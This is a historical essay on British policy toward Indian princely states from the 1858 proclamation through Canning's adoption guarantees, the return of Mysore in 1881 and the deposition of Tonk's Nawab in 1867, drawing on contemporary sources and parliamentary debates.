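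Ceremonies elsewhere varied in attendance and preparation. At Cuttack, on the east coast, some 20,000 people heard the proclamation in four languages. At Madras there had been no time to advertise the ceremony, and only the troops came. The Bombay Custom House flew the Union Jack upside down. In the Punjab every village received a copy, and the government sent translations to all the princes. Copies also went to rulers outside India. The British Library's *Vol 261 Squadron and Miscellaneous*, a file of letters from the British Residency in the Persian Gulf, includes one from the ruler of Muscat, who reported illuminating his town for three nights.

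The Victorian chapter says that all classes received the proclamation with "the deepest enthusiasm". Many Indians did send the Queen loyal addresses, some with thousands of signatures. But princes could hardly have sent disloyal ones, and some wanted favours. Ingram reported that the first reply from an Indian is said to have come from the Nawab of Bengal, who praised British rule for bringing prosperity and education. The Nawab had lost several of his princely privileges in 1853 and was trying to get them back.

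The Rajah of Cochin, who ruled a small state on the south-west coast, wrote a more revealing letter on 3 January 1859, which the London Gazette printed that July. He called himself a faithful ally and promised to conform "religiously" to his treaty with the Company, as the Queen had asked. He thanked her for resolving to allow no aggression against the princes and to protect their "ancient rights, usages and customs".

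The Queen had not quite said this. Her warning about aggression concerned attacks on her own dominions, and she had mentioned ancient usages in a passage about the laws for her subjects. The Rajah may have misunderstood, or he may have been stating the promise as he wished it to be understood. The British government published his generous version without correcting it. But he also made a large concession when he wrote that his "sovereign rights and privileges" could not be in better keeping than in the Queen's hands, since a fully independent ruler would have kept them himself.

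### Begum Hazrat Mahal's reply

Rebels were still fighting in Awadh when the proclamation appeared. Begum Hazrat Mahal, a wife of the deposed king Wajid Ali Shah, led the resistance in the name of her young son, Birjis Qadr, whom the rebels had put on the throne at Lucknow. She issued her own proclamation, where she went through the Queen's promises one by one and warned the people not to believe them.

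On the treaties, the Begum argued that if the Queen accepted everything the Company had arranged, nothing had changed. She named rulers whom the Company had dispossessed despite its agreements with them, including the Peshwa and the Sikh Maharaja of Lahore, and said it had also broken its treaties by taking Awadh. She asked why the Queen did not give Awadh back if she really wanted no more territory.

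She was equally scornful about religion. In the passage Ingram quoted, she accused the British of destroying temples and mosques on the pretence of making roads, sending clergymen into the streets to preach, and paying people to learn English sciences. She asked how anyone could believe, after all this, that they would leave religion alone.

The Begum was fighting for her son's throne, and her history was selective. She left out Awadh's promise of good government in the treaty of 1801. The Peshwa and the Sikhs had gone to war with the Company before they lost their states. Even so, her question about Awadh was fair, and the Queen's promise did not answer it, because it protected only states that still existed. The Begum also had reason to doubt that the new government would behave differently. In the same proclamation the Queen had confirmed all the Company's civil and military officers in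 their posts, so largely the same men would interpret the treaties.

Her argument did not save the rebellion. Resistance in Awadh collapsed within months, and she took refuge in Nepal.

### Holding the government to the Queen's words

J. M. Ludlow, a Christian socialist in London, called the proclamation "British India's Magna Charta". He predicted that officials might break all its promises, but "every promise will survive its own violation". He was largely right, although most people who appealed to the proclamation were subjects of British India, and most of them lost.

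Taylor described several such appeals. The British Indian Association, which spoke for Bengali landowners, invoked the proclamation against new legal codes that in effect exempted Europeans from the jurisdiction of the ordinary district courts. In 1868 Dadabhai Naoroji, a merchant and later a member of Parliament, petitioned for easier Indian entry to the civil service, which the Queen had promised to open to qualified people of any race. Henry Fawcett, a radical MP, took up the petition and told the Commons that Indians regarded the proclamation as "the charter of their liberties". By 1884 only eleven Indians had passed the entrance examination, which candidates had to take in England. In 1870 a barrister cited the proclamation on behalf of two Muslims whom the government was holding without trial, but the Calcutta High Court ruled against him.

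People kept citing the proclamation partly because it let them protest without seeming disloyal. A petitioner could accuse officials of disobeying the Queen while professing devotion to her. Pillai noted that opponents of the income tax used this argument, and that Gandhi was still using it in 1908, when he demanded rights for Indians in South Africa.

Princes who had lost their thrones also appealed to the Queen's words, and often wrote to her directly. They needed her more than Naoroji did, because he could lobby in Parliament while they had no court to appeal to and no vote. Officials responded by deciding which petitions she would see, so a deposed ruler who tried to go over the Viceroy's head could expect the Viceroy's own government to read his letter first. In 1872 twenty-two memorials from western India, mostly about inheritance and property, got past the officials and reached Buckingham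 Palace, but the Keeper of the Privy Purse sent them back to India.

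## Canning's guarantee of succession by adoption, 1860–62

The Queen's proclamation had left adopted heirs unprotected, so Canning began by individually assuring Sindhia, the rulers of Kashmir and Rewa, and a few others that the British would recognise heirs they adopted. In 1860 he proposed making the same promise to every prince who governed a state, and by the summer of 1862 most of the important princes had it in writing.

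### The despatch and Wood's reply

Canning proposed the guarantee in his despatch of 30 April 1860 to Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State for India. According to The Spectator, he reviewed the history of British dealings with the states and showed that their relation to the paramount power was still uncertain. He called the states breakwaters against the revolt and advised the government to let all Hindu princes adopt heirs, and to give Muslim princes an equivalent freedom to choose theirs.

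Lapse frightened the princes more than the other grounds for annexation did, because they could do nothing about it. As The Spectator pointed out, a prince could easily avoid rebelling, and he accepted in theory that he ought to govern fairly, but he could not ensure that he had a son. Every dynasty would eventually fail to produce one. If, hypothetically, one ruler in ten died without a son, about two dynasties in three would lapse within ten reigns. Even a loyal prince who governed well could therefore expect the British to absorb his state one day.

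Wood accepted the proposal in July, with one reservation about the rights of eldest sons. *The Spectator* dated his reply 20 July, but Major Evans Bell dated it 26 July in *The Empire in India* (1864), a collection of letters attacking Dalhousie's annexations. Bell dated Canning's side of the correspondence 26 April and 10 May, while *The Spectator* and Lee-Warner gave 30 April.

The government published the despatch in December 1860, so the princes could learn of the decision before receiving their own copies. It issued most of the formal grants, known as adoption sanads, in March 1862.

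### The terms of the promise

The Maharana of Udaipur received his sanad on 11 March 1862. He headed the most prestigious Hindu dynasty in India, and other Rajput princes took the mark of royalty on their foreheads from him. Canning sent the assurance to the Hindu rulers as a circular, and Bell printed a translation of the letter addressed to the Raja of Cochin. Almost every phrase in this short letter widens or narrows the promise.

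Canning began with the Queen's wish that the governments of the princes "who now govern their own territories should be perpetuated". This went further than her statement in 1858, when she had said only that she wanted no more land. The words "who now govern" limited the promise to rulers in charge of a state. She also wanted the "representation and dignity of their Houses" to continue, so the British could not keep the promise by preserving a state but giving it to someone outside the ruling family.

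The guarantee applied "on failure of natural heirs". Bell explained that under Hindu law a man without a son, grandson or other male descendant in the direct line ought to adopt, even if he had dozens of male relations. The nearest relation had no automatic claim, and might be ineligible for adoption because he was already married or belonged to the wrong generation. An English reader might have assumed that "natural heirs" included brothers and cousins. If officials had read the phrase that way, they could have defeated the purpose of the guarantee, though its next phrases made that reading harder to defend.

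Canning promised to recognise an adoption made "according to Hindoo Law and to the custom of your race". This let each family follow its own rules. In Cochin, for example, the throne passed through the female line, so a rule based on Rajput practice would have been useless there. The phrase also let the British judge whether an adoption followed the family's custom and reject the boy if it did not.

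The promise covered adoptions by the present ruler and by "future rulers of your State". The letter did not mention adoption by widows, which Bell described as their duty when a husband had died without adopting. This omission was serious because a family in the position of Nagpur's in 1853 could not have relied on the guarantee's wording.

Canning promised that such an adoption would be "recognised and confirmed". He thus gave British consent in advance, without saying that the directors had been wrong in 1849 to require it. A new ruler still needed British recognition.

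Finally, the promise would hold as long as the ruler's house was "loyal to the Crown" and faithful to its treaties, grants and engagements. The condition applied to the house, so on a strict reading one disloyal ruler could forfeit the guarantee for his descendants. Good government was not a separate condition, but a treaty could introduce it. The 1818 treaty with Dungarpur, a small Rajput state near Udaipur, said that its ruler was to be absolute in his territory, but also that its affairs should be settled according to British advice (Aitchison, 1909, *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements and Sanads*). Dungarpur received its adoption sanad on the same day as Udaipur. If its ruler ignored the advice, an official could argue that he had broken the condition on which his family's succession depended.

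### Muslim rulers and the eldest son

Adoption could not secure a Muslim dynasty, so Canning proposed that a Muslim prince choose his successor from his sons or, if he had none, from the other branches of the ruling house. Wood rejected the choice among sons and insisted that the eldest inherit.

The Spectator wrote that this one reservation "poisons the draught" for Muslim princes. It argued that if the eldest son was certain to inherit, his father could not punish him for disobedience, and discontented courtiers would gather round the son and wait for the father to die. The father would fear being poisoned. The paper added that the Ottoman sultans had imprisoned their children to avoid this danger. It also complained that primogeniture led to long minorities, because Indian rulers tended to die young and leave the throne to a child.

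Some of this was prejudice about what it called the "morbid imagination of an Asiatic", but the objection about minorities was sound, because a ruler who could choose might pass over a small boy for a grown man. But Wood's rule at least made the succession predictable, whereas a prince who could choose among his sons gave each of them a reason to plot against the others, and the British might not know who the heir was until the last moment.

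The guarantee finally given to Muslim rulers was narrower than Canning's proposal. The British promised to uphold any succession lawful under Islamic law if a ruler left no natural heir. This protected the state of a ruler without sons from lapse, but it did not help a ruler who wanted to disinherit his eldest son. Aitchison listed a separate sanad of this kind for the Nawab of Tonk, in Rajputana, dated 28 May 1862, eleven weeks after those of his Hindu neighbours.

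### Who received a sanad

The British probably issued about 150 adoption sanads. In Rajputana alone, Aitchison listed the sanad of 11 March 1862 for Udaipur and at least fifteen other states. These states ranged from Karauli, an old Rajput state, to Shahpura, whose chief held one of his districts under a British grant of 1848. Officials no longer had to ask, as they had under Dalhousie, whether a state was an old ally or a British creation.

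If the estimate of 150 is about right, most of the 680 or so states that Lee-Warner later counted did not have a sanad. Many of these were tiny states in Gujarat, whose chiefs had lost their courts to British officers and hardly governed. Bell described the guarantee as covering every chief above the rank of jagirdar, a holder of land or revenue granted in return for service. In practice, the British seem to have cared more about whether a chief governed than about his title.

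Kurundwar, a jagir guaranteed by treaty in the Maratha country south of Bombay, shows who qualified for the guarantee of adoption and who did not. In 1855 the Company let the ruling family divide it. The eldest son received his share with full rights of sovereignty, while two younger sons and a grandson received theirs as noblemen of British India. The junior branches later exercised some jurisdiction, but only under British authority. Lee-Warner recorded that the senior branch received an adoption sanad and the junior branch did not. In 1864 the government told the younger men that it would carefully consider any request to adopt, but again refused them a sanad. This left them in much the same position as the Raja of Satara before 1848, able to ask permission to adopt but with no guarantee of receiving it.

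The Raja of Mysore received no letter because British officers had been administering his state since 1831. Bell believed that Canning had chosen the words "who now govern their own territories" to exclude the Raja alone. Canning may well have had Mysore in mind, but the same test also excluded lesser chiefs, as in Kurundwar.

### The powers that Britain kept

Canning explicitly kept the right to interfere. In his minute of 30 April 1860, as quoted by Lee-Warner, he wrote that the guarantee would not stop the government from "stepping in to set right such serious abuses" as might threaten part of the country with anarchy, or from taking temporary charge of a state "when there shall be sufficient reason to do so". He added that this had long been British practice. Only the first power was tied to a threat of disorder, and the British would judge for themselves what counted as a sufficient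 reason to use the second.

Yet at almost the same time, Canning seemed to promise one prince the opposite. On 5 May 1860 he gave the Maharaja of Patiala, whose troops had guarded the road to Delhi, a sanad promising that the British would receive no complaints from any of the Maharaja's subjects, including his relatives, his servants and the holders of land granted by the state. Lee-Warner contrasted this with Canning's minute, which he said was recorded "five weeks previously", but the dates he gives are five days apart.

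Canning almost certainly meant both statements, because five days gave him little time to change his mind or forget what he had written, as he might have in five weeks. The statements are compatible, since a government can refuse to hear appeals from a prince's subjects and still intervene if his state is collapsing. The promise was valuable to the Maharaja because discontented nobles and cousins could no longer go over his head to a British officer. In Udaipur, by contrast, an agreement between the Maharana and his nobles, which a British officer negotiated in 1854 and Aitchison printed, let anyone "high or low" appeal to the political agent. But in Patiala, refusing to hear complaints also meant that the British would learn of misgovernment later, when it might already be serious enough to justify intervention.

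In return, the Maharaja agreed to co-operate if a hostile force appeared in the neighbourhood, to supply materials for railways and imperial roads at current rates, and to give the land for them free. His previous sanad, of 1847, had required him to maintain military roads to a width fixed by a British engineer. Lee-Warner noted that the new military clause went almost beyond the old terms, even though Canning was rewarding an ally.

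Confiscation for rebellion also remained possible. The British had used it freely after 1857, though the government in London did not always support it. Bell credited two successive Secretaries of State, Lord Stanley and Wood, with insisting on the restoration of Dhar when Canning, advised by Durand, wanted to keep it. A family accused of rebellion could therefore hope that London would review its case, but had no right to a review.

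The British also continued to recognise each new ruler. Lee-Warner derived this power, and the guardianship of princes who were children, from the royal prerogative, and he noted that Sindhia's family had accepted both in writing. Recognition could mean overriding a ruler's wishes about his succession, even when he had sons. When the chief of Ali Rajpur, a small state in central India, died in 1862, he left a will dividing the state between two of his sons. The British set the will aside and recognised the elder as ruler of the whole. They did so to keep the state from being broken up, and perhaps they were right.

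### Why a promise to everyone mattered

Canning's earlier assurances to a few families had given other princes no security, since permission for Sindhia to adopt showed only that Sindhia was in favour. Under the doctrine of lapse, each annexation had also alarmed rulers unconnected with the state concerned, because they saw how the British might treat their own states.

The Nizams of Hyderabad watched their neighbours in this way, although as Muslims they had nothing to fear from a refused adoption. In 1853, when the British were pressing him to hand over territory, the old Nizam told the Resident that he would feel disgraced. He had heard that an Englishman thought he should be content with a pension, like the Nawab of the Carnatic, and do nothing but eat, sleep and pray. Two years later the British ended the Nawab's title too. Bell repeated a report, current in Madras, that the new Nizam,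 the most important British ally in the south, protested in open court about the loss of the title in August 1857, in the middle of the revolt, and said the British might treat him or his heir the same way. The report is hearsay, though Bell thought it came from good authority.

The Spectator expected the general guarantee to end this shared anxiety. "When all are alike secure," it argued, "individual discontent can find no support." A prince might still resent a lost district or an insult from a Resident, but his neighbours would no longer see his quarrel as the start of their own ruin. They would also risk losing their own guarantees if they joined him, so a rebel would have to fight the empire with the resources of a single province.

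The reasoning is convincing up to a point, but the danger had been smaller than The Spectator implied. Fear of annexation had not united the princes in 1857, when they had more cause for it than they ever would again. The guarantee probably did less to break up an existing alliance than to make a future one unlikely. It also removed only one common fear. In the same article The Spectator predicted a new kind of annexation, "not of lands but powers". The princes had already lost the right to make war and were losing control of trade. The Spectator expected that they would soon lose the power to execute people without trial, and that Residents would enforce legal codes in their states until the princes subsided "painlessly into Peers". It did not consider whether this shared loss of power might give the princes a new reason to unite. But the losses would come gradually and at different times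 in different states, and they were a much weaker reason to risk a throne than annexation had been.

### Bell's verdict

Bell welcomed the guarantee as "a graceful retreat from an offensive and untenable position", but objected that Canning and Wood wrote as if they were doing the princes a favour. He held that a Hindu ruler had never needed anybody's permission to adopt. The Mughal emperors and the Peshwas had demanded a payment or some act of homage when a subordinate chief succeeded, and had settled disputes between rival heirs, but he maintained that they had never forbidden an adoption. The British, he argued, had even less right to forbid one, because they had signed treaties with many of these rulers on equal terms.

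Bell was arguing against a common opinion. In January 1861 The Times approved of Canning's policy but described British consent to an adoption as in effect a fresh grant of the state. The Quarterly Review expressed surprise that the government should give up a power that the Review believed had always belonged to the rulers of India. Bell's history is close to what Sir George Clerk had argued over Satara, and the 1854 agreement in Udaipur gives it a little support. Nobles there could adopt the next male heir "with the knowledge of the Maharana", and most of them paid him three-quarters of a year's produce on taking up an estate. This suggests that the Maharana expected to be told and paid but could not refuse an adoption. But it was a recent agreement in one state, and a British officer had negotiated it.

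Bell feared that if the British had only waived a power as a favour, rather than admitted the princes' right, "some future Dalhousie" might use that power again when the government felt strong. He was correct that Canning had never disowned it, but admitting a right may not have protected the princes any better. The adopted heirs of Satara and Jhansi had claimed a right without success, because no court could enforce it. A written promise in the Queen's name, sent to rulers all over India, was harder to break quietly.

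Bell also wanted to go much further than Canning. He thought the British held more of India than they could defend, and proposed giving large inland districts to the princes and keeping the coast. He argued that a native state was responsible for its own peace, whereas an annexed one needed a garrison. About 75,000 British soldiers were then serving in India, and he hoped his plan might reduce the number to 40,000 in ten years. He still wanted Britain to remain supreme. "It is because I wish to extend British influence," he wrote, "that I would contract British possessions."

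Events in Udaipur gave Bell an early reason to doubt that official habits had changed. A council of regency governed the state for its Maharana, who was a child. One of its finance officers had embezzled two million rupees, and the head of its police had beaten confessions out of two men and put them to death with great cruelty. The council defended the finance officer and let the police chief escape. In August 1863, seventeen months after the date of the adoption sanad, the Viceroy gave the British political agent the highest judicial, police and financial powers in the state until the boy came of age. Bell agreed that the British had to act, but he would have sent an experienced Indian minister, such as Dinkar Rao, who had run Gwalior for Sindhia. By October British troops were on their way to Udaipur because the agent feared a rising at a festival. The Viceroy had promised to return the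 government to the Maharana when he grew up, but Bell thought that very few people in Rajputana believed this promise.

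## The return of Mysore to its ruling family, 1831–1881

Mysore gave people in Rajputana good reason to doubt that the British would ever hand Udaipur back. British officers had governed this southern state, about the size of Scotland, since 1831, and its Raja had neither a natural heir nor an adoption sanad. Applying the new policy in Mysore meant giving up a government the British were already running, with a revenue of about £1 million a year, whereas in most of India they had only to leave the princes' territory alone.

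### The takeover of 1831

The British had put the Raja on his throne. In 1799 the Company and the Nizam defeated Tipu Sultan, whose father had pushed aside the Hindu Wodeyar dynasty, and divided his lands by a Partition Treaty. Lord Wellesley gave what was left of Mysore to a five-year-old Wodeyar, Krishnaraja III. In a separate Subsidiary Treaty with the boy, the Company promised him protection in return for an annual subsidy, later put at 2.45 million rupees. The treaty also allowed the British to intervene in his government if he ruled badly or if the subsidy seemed at risk.

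Lord William Bentinck used this power in 1831, after part of the state rebelled. According to a National Archives catalogue entry, two commissioners took over the administration, and Colonel Mark Cubbon governed alone from 1834. In 1843 Lord Ellenborough abolished the post of Resident as unnecessary and gave its duties to the commissioner, which made the officer ruling in the Raja's place also his official channel to the British government.

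Krishnaraja kept his title and his palace. The House of Commons' *East India (Mysore Government)* (1878), a collection of official letters, gives his income as 350,000 rupees a year plus a fifth of the net revenue. By 1864 Cubbon's thrift had left a surplus of 10.2 million rupees in the Mysore treasuries, and the Raja asked for all of it. The Viceroy, Sir John Lawrence, used a considerable part to pay the Raja's debts and invested three million rupees to support the Raja's relatives and dependants after his death. Lawrence's government later explained that it had set up this fund because it expected Mysore to lapse to the British, who would then have had to support these people.

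### The case for annexation

The Raja petitioned almost every Governor-General to give him back his government. *Remarks on the Mysore Blue Book*, a tract supporting him, conceded that five successive heads of the Indian government had refused him, and that a majority of the Secretary of State's advisory council agreed with them. In 1865, when he was about seventy, he adopted a two-year-old boy from his own clan and informed Lawrence. The British now had to decide whether to preserve the state after his death.

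Dalhousie had argued that the Subsidiary Treaty was personal to the Raja because it named him but not his heirs, so Mysore would lapse when he died. Canning gave different reasons for leaving the Raja out of his guarantee of successions. He told London that the Raja was not governing his state, did not wish to adopt, and intended to leave Mysore to the British in his will. Sir Charles Wood upheld the refusal to reinstate the Raja. When the Raja adopted a boy, he contradicted Canning's account of his wishes. Lawrence returned to Dalhousie's reading of the treaty and refused to recognise the boy.

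Lord William Hay, a member of Parliament, found the best evidence for that reading in Wellesley's papers at the British Museum and described it to the Commons in 1867, in a debate printed in Hansard. One draft of the Partition Treaty had granted Mysore to the Raja "and his heirs for ever", but somebody had struck out these words and written beside them, "This is unnecessary and dangerous." The draft Subsidiary Treaty opened by binding the parties' "heirs and successors" for as long as the sun and moon should endure. The final version kept the phrase about the sun and moon but omitted the heirs and successors. In 1801 Wellesley's brother Henry, who had helped negotiate the settlement, wrote that the British could change the form of government in Mysore when the Raja died.

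Sir Henry Rawlinson, another member, answered that everyone had taken hereditary succession for granted. He thought Wellesley had left out the heirs to keep his freedom to change how Mysore was governed, which would explain why mentioning them was both unnecessary and dangerous. He said that a king for life only was unknown in Indian history. He also pointed out that both Dalhousie and Canning had taken seriously the Raja's supposed plan to bequeath Mysore, which someone with only a life interest could not do. Hay, who had opened the debate, had already dismissed the talk of a bequest as a trick to make Canning recognise a right the Raja did not have.

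If the grant was personal and ended with the Raja's life, the land should return to the powers that had made it, including the Nizam. Lawrence held that the Nizam had since given up his rights in the region. Hay showed that the Nizam had ceded only particular districts, in place of a cash subsidy, and that his claim to Mysore could not arise until the Raja died. Annexation might therefore have started a quarrel with the ally the British had most feared losing in 1857.

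Hay's drafts are good evidence that Wellesley wanted to avoid a commitment, but weaker evidence of what the Raja had accepted, because the treaty he was party to contained neither the deleted words nor any statement that his rights would end at his death. The treaty's text could support either side, so ministers had to make a political decision.

### How London overruled Calcutta

In July 1866 a Conservative government took office, with Lord Cranborne, the future prime minister Lord Salisbury, as Secretary of State for India. Hay reported that Cranborne soon sent a secret order that nobody was to take steps towards annexing Mysore when the Raja died. A member of his council doubted that the order was legal. In February 1867 Cranborne told the Commons that the Raja's rights "terminated with his life", which was also Dalhousie's legal view, but he rejected Dalhousie's policy of annexation and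 said the state should continue under an Indian ruler.

Sir Stafford Northcote became Secretary of State for India in March 1867 and sent the formal decision on 16 April. The Raja's adopted son would succeed him. If the Raja died while the boy was a child, the British would go on governing in the boy's name and would settle new terms before he took charge. Northcote avoided the legal question by declining "a minute examination of the Treaties of 1799". Hay complained that this left the dispute as open as ever. This also let the British preserve the dynasty without admitting that its next ruler would inherit the old treaty.

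Evans Bell, the officer who had attacked Dalhousie's annexations, was the most persistent campaigner for Mysore. He devoted several letters in his 1864 collection to the cause and then wrote a book about it, *The Mysore Reversion*. His main objection to the personal reading of the treaty was that a state was a corporate body that outlived its ruler, so a treaty with the ruler bound the British to the state. In *Retrospects and Prospects of Indian Policy* (1868), Bell credited Cranborne and Northcote with having "saved the Native State of Mysore", but he attributed this to fresher and younger minds in office, not to Conservative principles, and noted that members of both parties had supported the cause. He also observed that the recent acts of restitution to Indian princes had come from London, against the advice of Calcutta. According to Bell, the Duke of Argyll, then a minister, was still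 doing his best to promote annexation in 1863.

The Raja's other allies had very different motives. Sir Frederick Currie, who had once defended the adopted heir of Karauli, now sat on the Secretary of State's council and complained that Wood had not summarised the Raja's case fairly. Cubbon had accepted annexation while it was official policy, but after the Queen's proclamation he saw no pretext for refusing an heir. Patrick Smollett, an MP who spoke for the Raja, gave most of the credit to Europeans with large holdings in Mysore, who preferred living under an Indian prince to joining British India.

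Smollett also claimed that 999 in every 1,000 Mysoreans would vote for the dynasty. Bell had written in 1861 that almost every province of India would choose a native prince if it could vote, though he added that he had no respect for counting heads. Nobody tested either claim, and the people of Mysore had no part in the decision.

### The long minority

Krishnaraja died in March 1868, thirty-six years after he last governed Mysore. His heir, Chamarajendra, was five. Lawrence's government recognised the boy by proclamation but wanted to delay his enthronement until he had come of age, proved fit to rule and been given the terms on which he would rule. According to Shama Rao's *Modern Mysore* (1936), people in Mysore began to fear that the proclamation was worthless. Shama Rao was a retired Mysore official who dedicated his book to the royal family, but the official letters he quoted confirm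 the government's reluctance. London again took the more generous view, and British officers seated the child on the throne on 23 September 1868.

The heir's age made some delay unavoidable, but Hay had feared that the British would also use the delay to make their own system permanent. Cubbon had governed mainly through Indian officials. After 1862 his successors brought in the methods of British India, and by Hay's figures the yearly cost of European salaries rose from about £18,000 to £80,000. Hay argued that no Indian ruler could work such a system, and that training the prince would be useless unless the British also trained Indians to hold office under him. Two months after Northcote's decision, Lawrence's government asked for higher salaries for its British officers in Mysore. Northcote wrote back in November about strengthening the Indian part of the administration.

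In 1875 Cranborne, now Lord Salisbury and again Secretary of State, told the Government of India to start adapting the administration for the Maharaja's rule. Then the rains failed for three years running. Food prices rose to three to six times their usual level, and the 1881 census counted about 870,000 fewer people than that of 1871, a loss of 17 per cent. The famine also used up a surplus of about ten million rupees and left Mysore owing the Government of India eight million. Officials did not return to the terms of the transfer until November 1878.

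### The Instrument of Transfer

The Governor of Madras presented Chamarajendra with the Instrument of Transfer at Mysore on 25 March 1881, soon after he turned eighteen. According to Hansard, Lord Hartington, the Secretary of State, had told the Commons the day before that a volume of papers on the arrangements was still being prepared. Parliament therefore did not have the full terms before they took effect.

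The Maharaja and his successors would hold Mysore as long as they remained loyal to the Crown and kept to the conditions of the transfer. No succession would be valid until the Governor-General recognised it, and he could pass over an heir who was obviously unfit. The Maharaja could deal with other states only through the British, and he needed their approval to employ Europeans. Only the British could try European British subjects, and they could take over jurisdiction on railway land.

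The military conditions, which Lee-Warner quoted, let the Governor-General fix the size of the Mysore army "from time to time". The Maharaja needed permission to build a fort or import arms. The British could set up a cantonment wherever they thought one necessary, and the Maharaja had to keep the surrounding land sanitary and could not tax the troops' supplies. Lee-Warner argued that other princes had already accepted such limits, expressly or by silence, and that Mysore was unusual only in having them all in one document.

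The conditions on internal government went further than those in most treaties. The Maharaja could not change any law in force at the transfer, or materially change the system of administration, without British consent. Land settlements and title deeds granted under British rule would stand unless a court altered them. He had to follow the Governor-General's advice on finance, taxation, justice and much else. If he broke any condition, the Governor-General could take the territory back and govern it directly.

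The British justified these guarantees on the grounds that two generations had grown up under regular courts and written laws, and that English settlers had invested in land because they trusted British administration. European landholders had helped to save the dynasty in 1867, but by 1878 officials were citing the landholders' interests as a reason to restrict it.

The table compares the main terms before and after the transfer, using figures from Shama Rao and the House of Commons papers.

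| | Under British administration | After March 1881 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual subsidy to the British | 2.45 million rupees | 3.5 million, with the increase postponed for five years |
| Cavalry | 4,000 required since 1807; about 1,000 kept by 1880 | About 1,000, for internal order |
| Island of Seringapatam | Mysore paid 50,000 rupees a year in rent | Given to Mysore free of rent |
| Ruler's income | 350,000 rupees and a fifth of net revenue | 1.3 million rupees, limited to 1 million for five years |
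| Head of the administration | A British Chief Commissioner | The Maharaja, with a dewan and council |
| Bangalore cantonment | Governed with the rest of Mysore | Under British jurisdiction, though the Maharaja kept nominal sovereignty |

Officials used the cavalry to justify the increase in the subsidy. They reckoned that 3,000 of the 4,000 horsemen had been meant for defence against outside enemies. The new Maharaja would no longer have to provide these men, so he would pay the 1.05 million rupees they would have cost. But Mysore had not been keeping them, because the British had cut the force to save money while they were running the state. Hartington thought the total fair, but postponed the increase because of the famine debt.

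Once the increase took effect, fixed British receipts from Mysore would be a million rupees a year higher than before, even without the rent for Seringapatam. Lawrence's government had put the state's ordinary surplus for 1865–66 at nearly 800,000 rupees, on receipts of 10.9 million. The additional payment was therefore larger than the surplus the British would have gained by annexing Mysore in that year, and it was due in bad years as well as good. But by restoring the ruling family, the British gave up many well-paid posts, daily control of the government, and the chance to stop much of the ruler's allowance, which annexation would have allowed.

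### Restitution or a grant on conditions

At the ceremony the Governor of Madras called the transfer a practical proof that the Queen meant to keep her promises of 1858. In May 1879 the Viceroy, Lord Lytton, had privately called it an experiment and a new departure in policy towards all the states. He argued that the princes no longer had to fear conquest or annexation, that this security had removed the natural checks on bad government, and that the British therefore had to intervene often. He wanted to limit rulers' personal power in advance whenever an opportunity arose, with Mysore as the precedent.

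Critics had earlier made the same argument about the subsidiary alliances, and Lytton now applied it to the end of annexation. He reasoned that the promise to preserve the states gave Britain a reason to supervise them more closely, but he produced no evidence that princes had governed worse since 1858.

Lytton's government called the new system constitutional, meaning that it followed fixed rules, not that it answered to the people. Ministers could record their advice but could not act independently of the Maharaja. Only the British could enforce the limits on his power. James Gordon, formerly the Maharaja's guardian and then Chief Commissioner, became the first Resident under the new system, and a British judge presided over the chief court.

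Even so, the Maharaja had real freedom to act. Gordon had proposed an assembly of landholders, retired officials and other leading men, but Lytton's government thought it premature because nobody had tried one in British India. Five months after the transfer, with Gordon's encouragement, the Maharaja created a Representative Assembly. Its 144 members, all nominated by district officers, met on 7 October 1881 to hear the dewan, Rangacharlu, explain the finances. The assembly had no power over the finances, but in creating it Mysore's Indian government had gone beyond British practice.

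The dynasty regained its throne, but not the position it had held under the treaty of 1799. Officials stated that the new settlement superseded all earlier engagements and described the Instrument as the family's title deed. Britain was returning Mysore as a grant on its own terms, which it could do because Northcote had said nothing about the old treaty. If he had ruled that the treaty was hereditary, Chamarajendra could have claimed the old subsidy and objected to the new limits on his laws. His claim would not have been very strong, since that treaty also let the British interfere and demand extra contributions. The Instrument was as detailed as a contract, but the young Chamarajendra had little chance to bargain over it, and the Governor-General had the final say in any dispute over the succession.

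In 1913, when the Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, visited Mysore, a treaty with Chamarajendra's son replaced the Instrument. It raised the Maharaja's standing, because a treaty is an agreement between two governments, but left most of his obligations in place. The National Archives of India's 1921 file *Representation from the Mysore Darbar* shows that Mysore still owed 3.5 million rupees a year. Mysore was asking for a reduction and also claiming the surplus revenue of the Bangalore cantonment. The British offered to discuss a lower subsidy and a single payment of 700,000 rupees if Mysore dropped its claim to future surpluses. Under Lord Irwin, Viceroy from 1926 to 1931, they reduced the subsidy by 1.05 million rupees, the amount they had added in 1881.

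## Deposing a ruler and keeping the state: Tonk, Baroda and Manipur

The Instrument of 1881 let the British take Mysore back if its Maharaja broke the conditions. Most princes had signed nothing so explicit, and the Queen had said she wanted no more territory. The British punished such a ruler by removing him and giving his state to a relative. The Company had done this before, when it deposed a raja of Satara in 1839 and enthroned his brother, but it could also annex a badly governed state, as it did in Awadh. Once the British had dealt with the rebels of 1857, deposition was in practice the heaviest penalty they imposed. Lee-Warner thought some of the earlier annexations would have been unnecessary if the Company had deposed rulers more readily.

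### Tonk, 1867

Tonk was a small Muslim-ruled state in Rajputana. Its Nawab, Muhammad Ali Khan, had long been quarrelling with his most powerful vassal, the Hindu chief of Lawa. On 1 August 1867 the chief's uncle and fourteen followers died in Tonk city. The Lawa side said the Nawab's minister had invited the men to his house and had them killed. The Tonk side said they had come uninvited, behaved insultingly and died in the fight that followed.

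Two British political officers, Captain Bruce and his superior, Colonel Eden, agreed that there was no judicial evidence against the Nawab, but both believed he had known of the plan. Bruce thought he had meant only to seize the men, while Eden thought he had meant to kill them. The Government of India accepted Eden's view and deposed the Nawab. The British Library's *Papers regarding Tonk State* record that his son Muhammad Ibrahim Ali Khan replaced him. A council of regency governed at first. The British had guaranteed the Tonk succession in 1862, and they kept that guarantee by leaving the throne in the family.

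The former Nawab lived in exile at Benares, in British India, and the Governor-General refused him permission to visit England, according to Hansard. He petitioned to regain his throne and enclosed several pamphlets, including his own account of the case, according to the British Library's *Memorial to the Secretary of State for India*.

In 1872 Sir Charles Wingfield, a former Chief Commissioner of Awadh, asked the Commons to send the case to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal. In his speech, printed in Hansard, he took no position on the Nawab's guilt. He complained that nobody had told the Nawab he needed to defend himself, that Bruce had taken some evidence in private, and that the Nawab did not get copies of the officers' reports until a year after he was deposed. Wingfield thought it monstrous to treat a prince worse than the humblest British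 subject accused of a crime.

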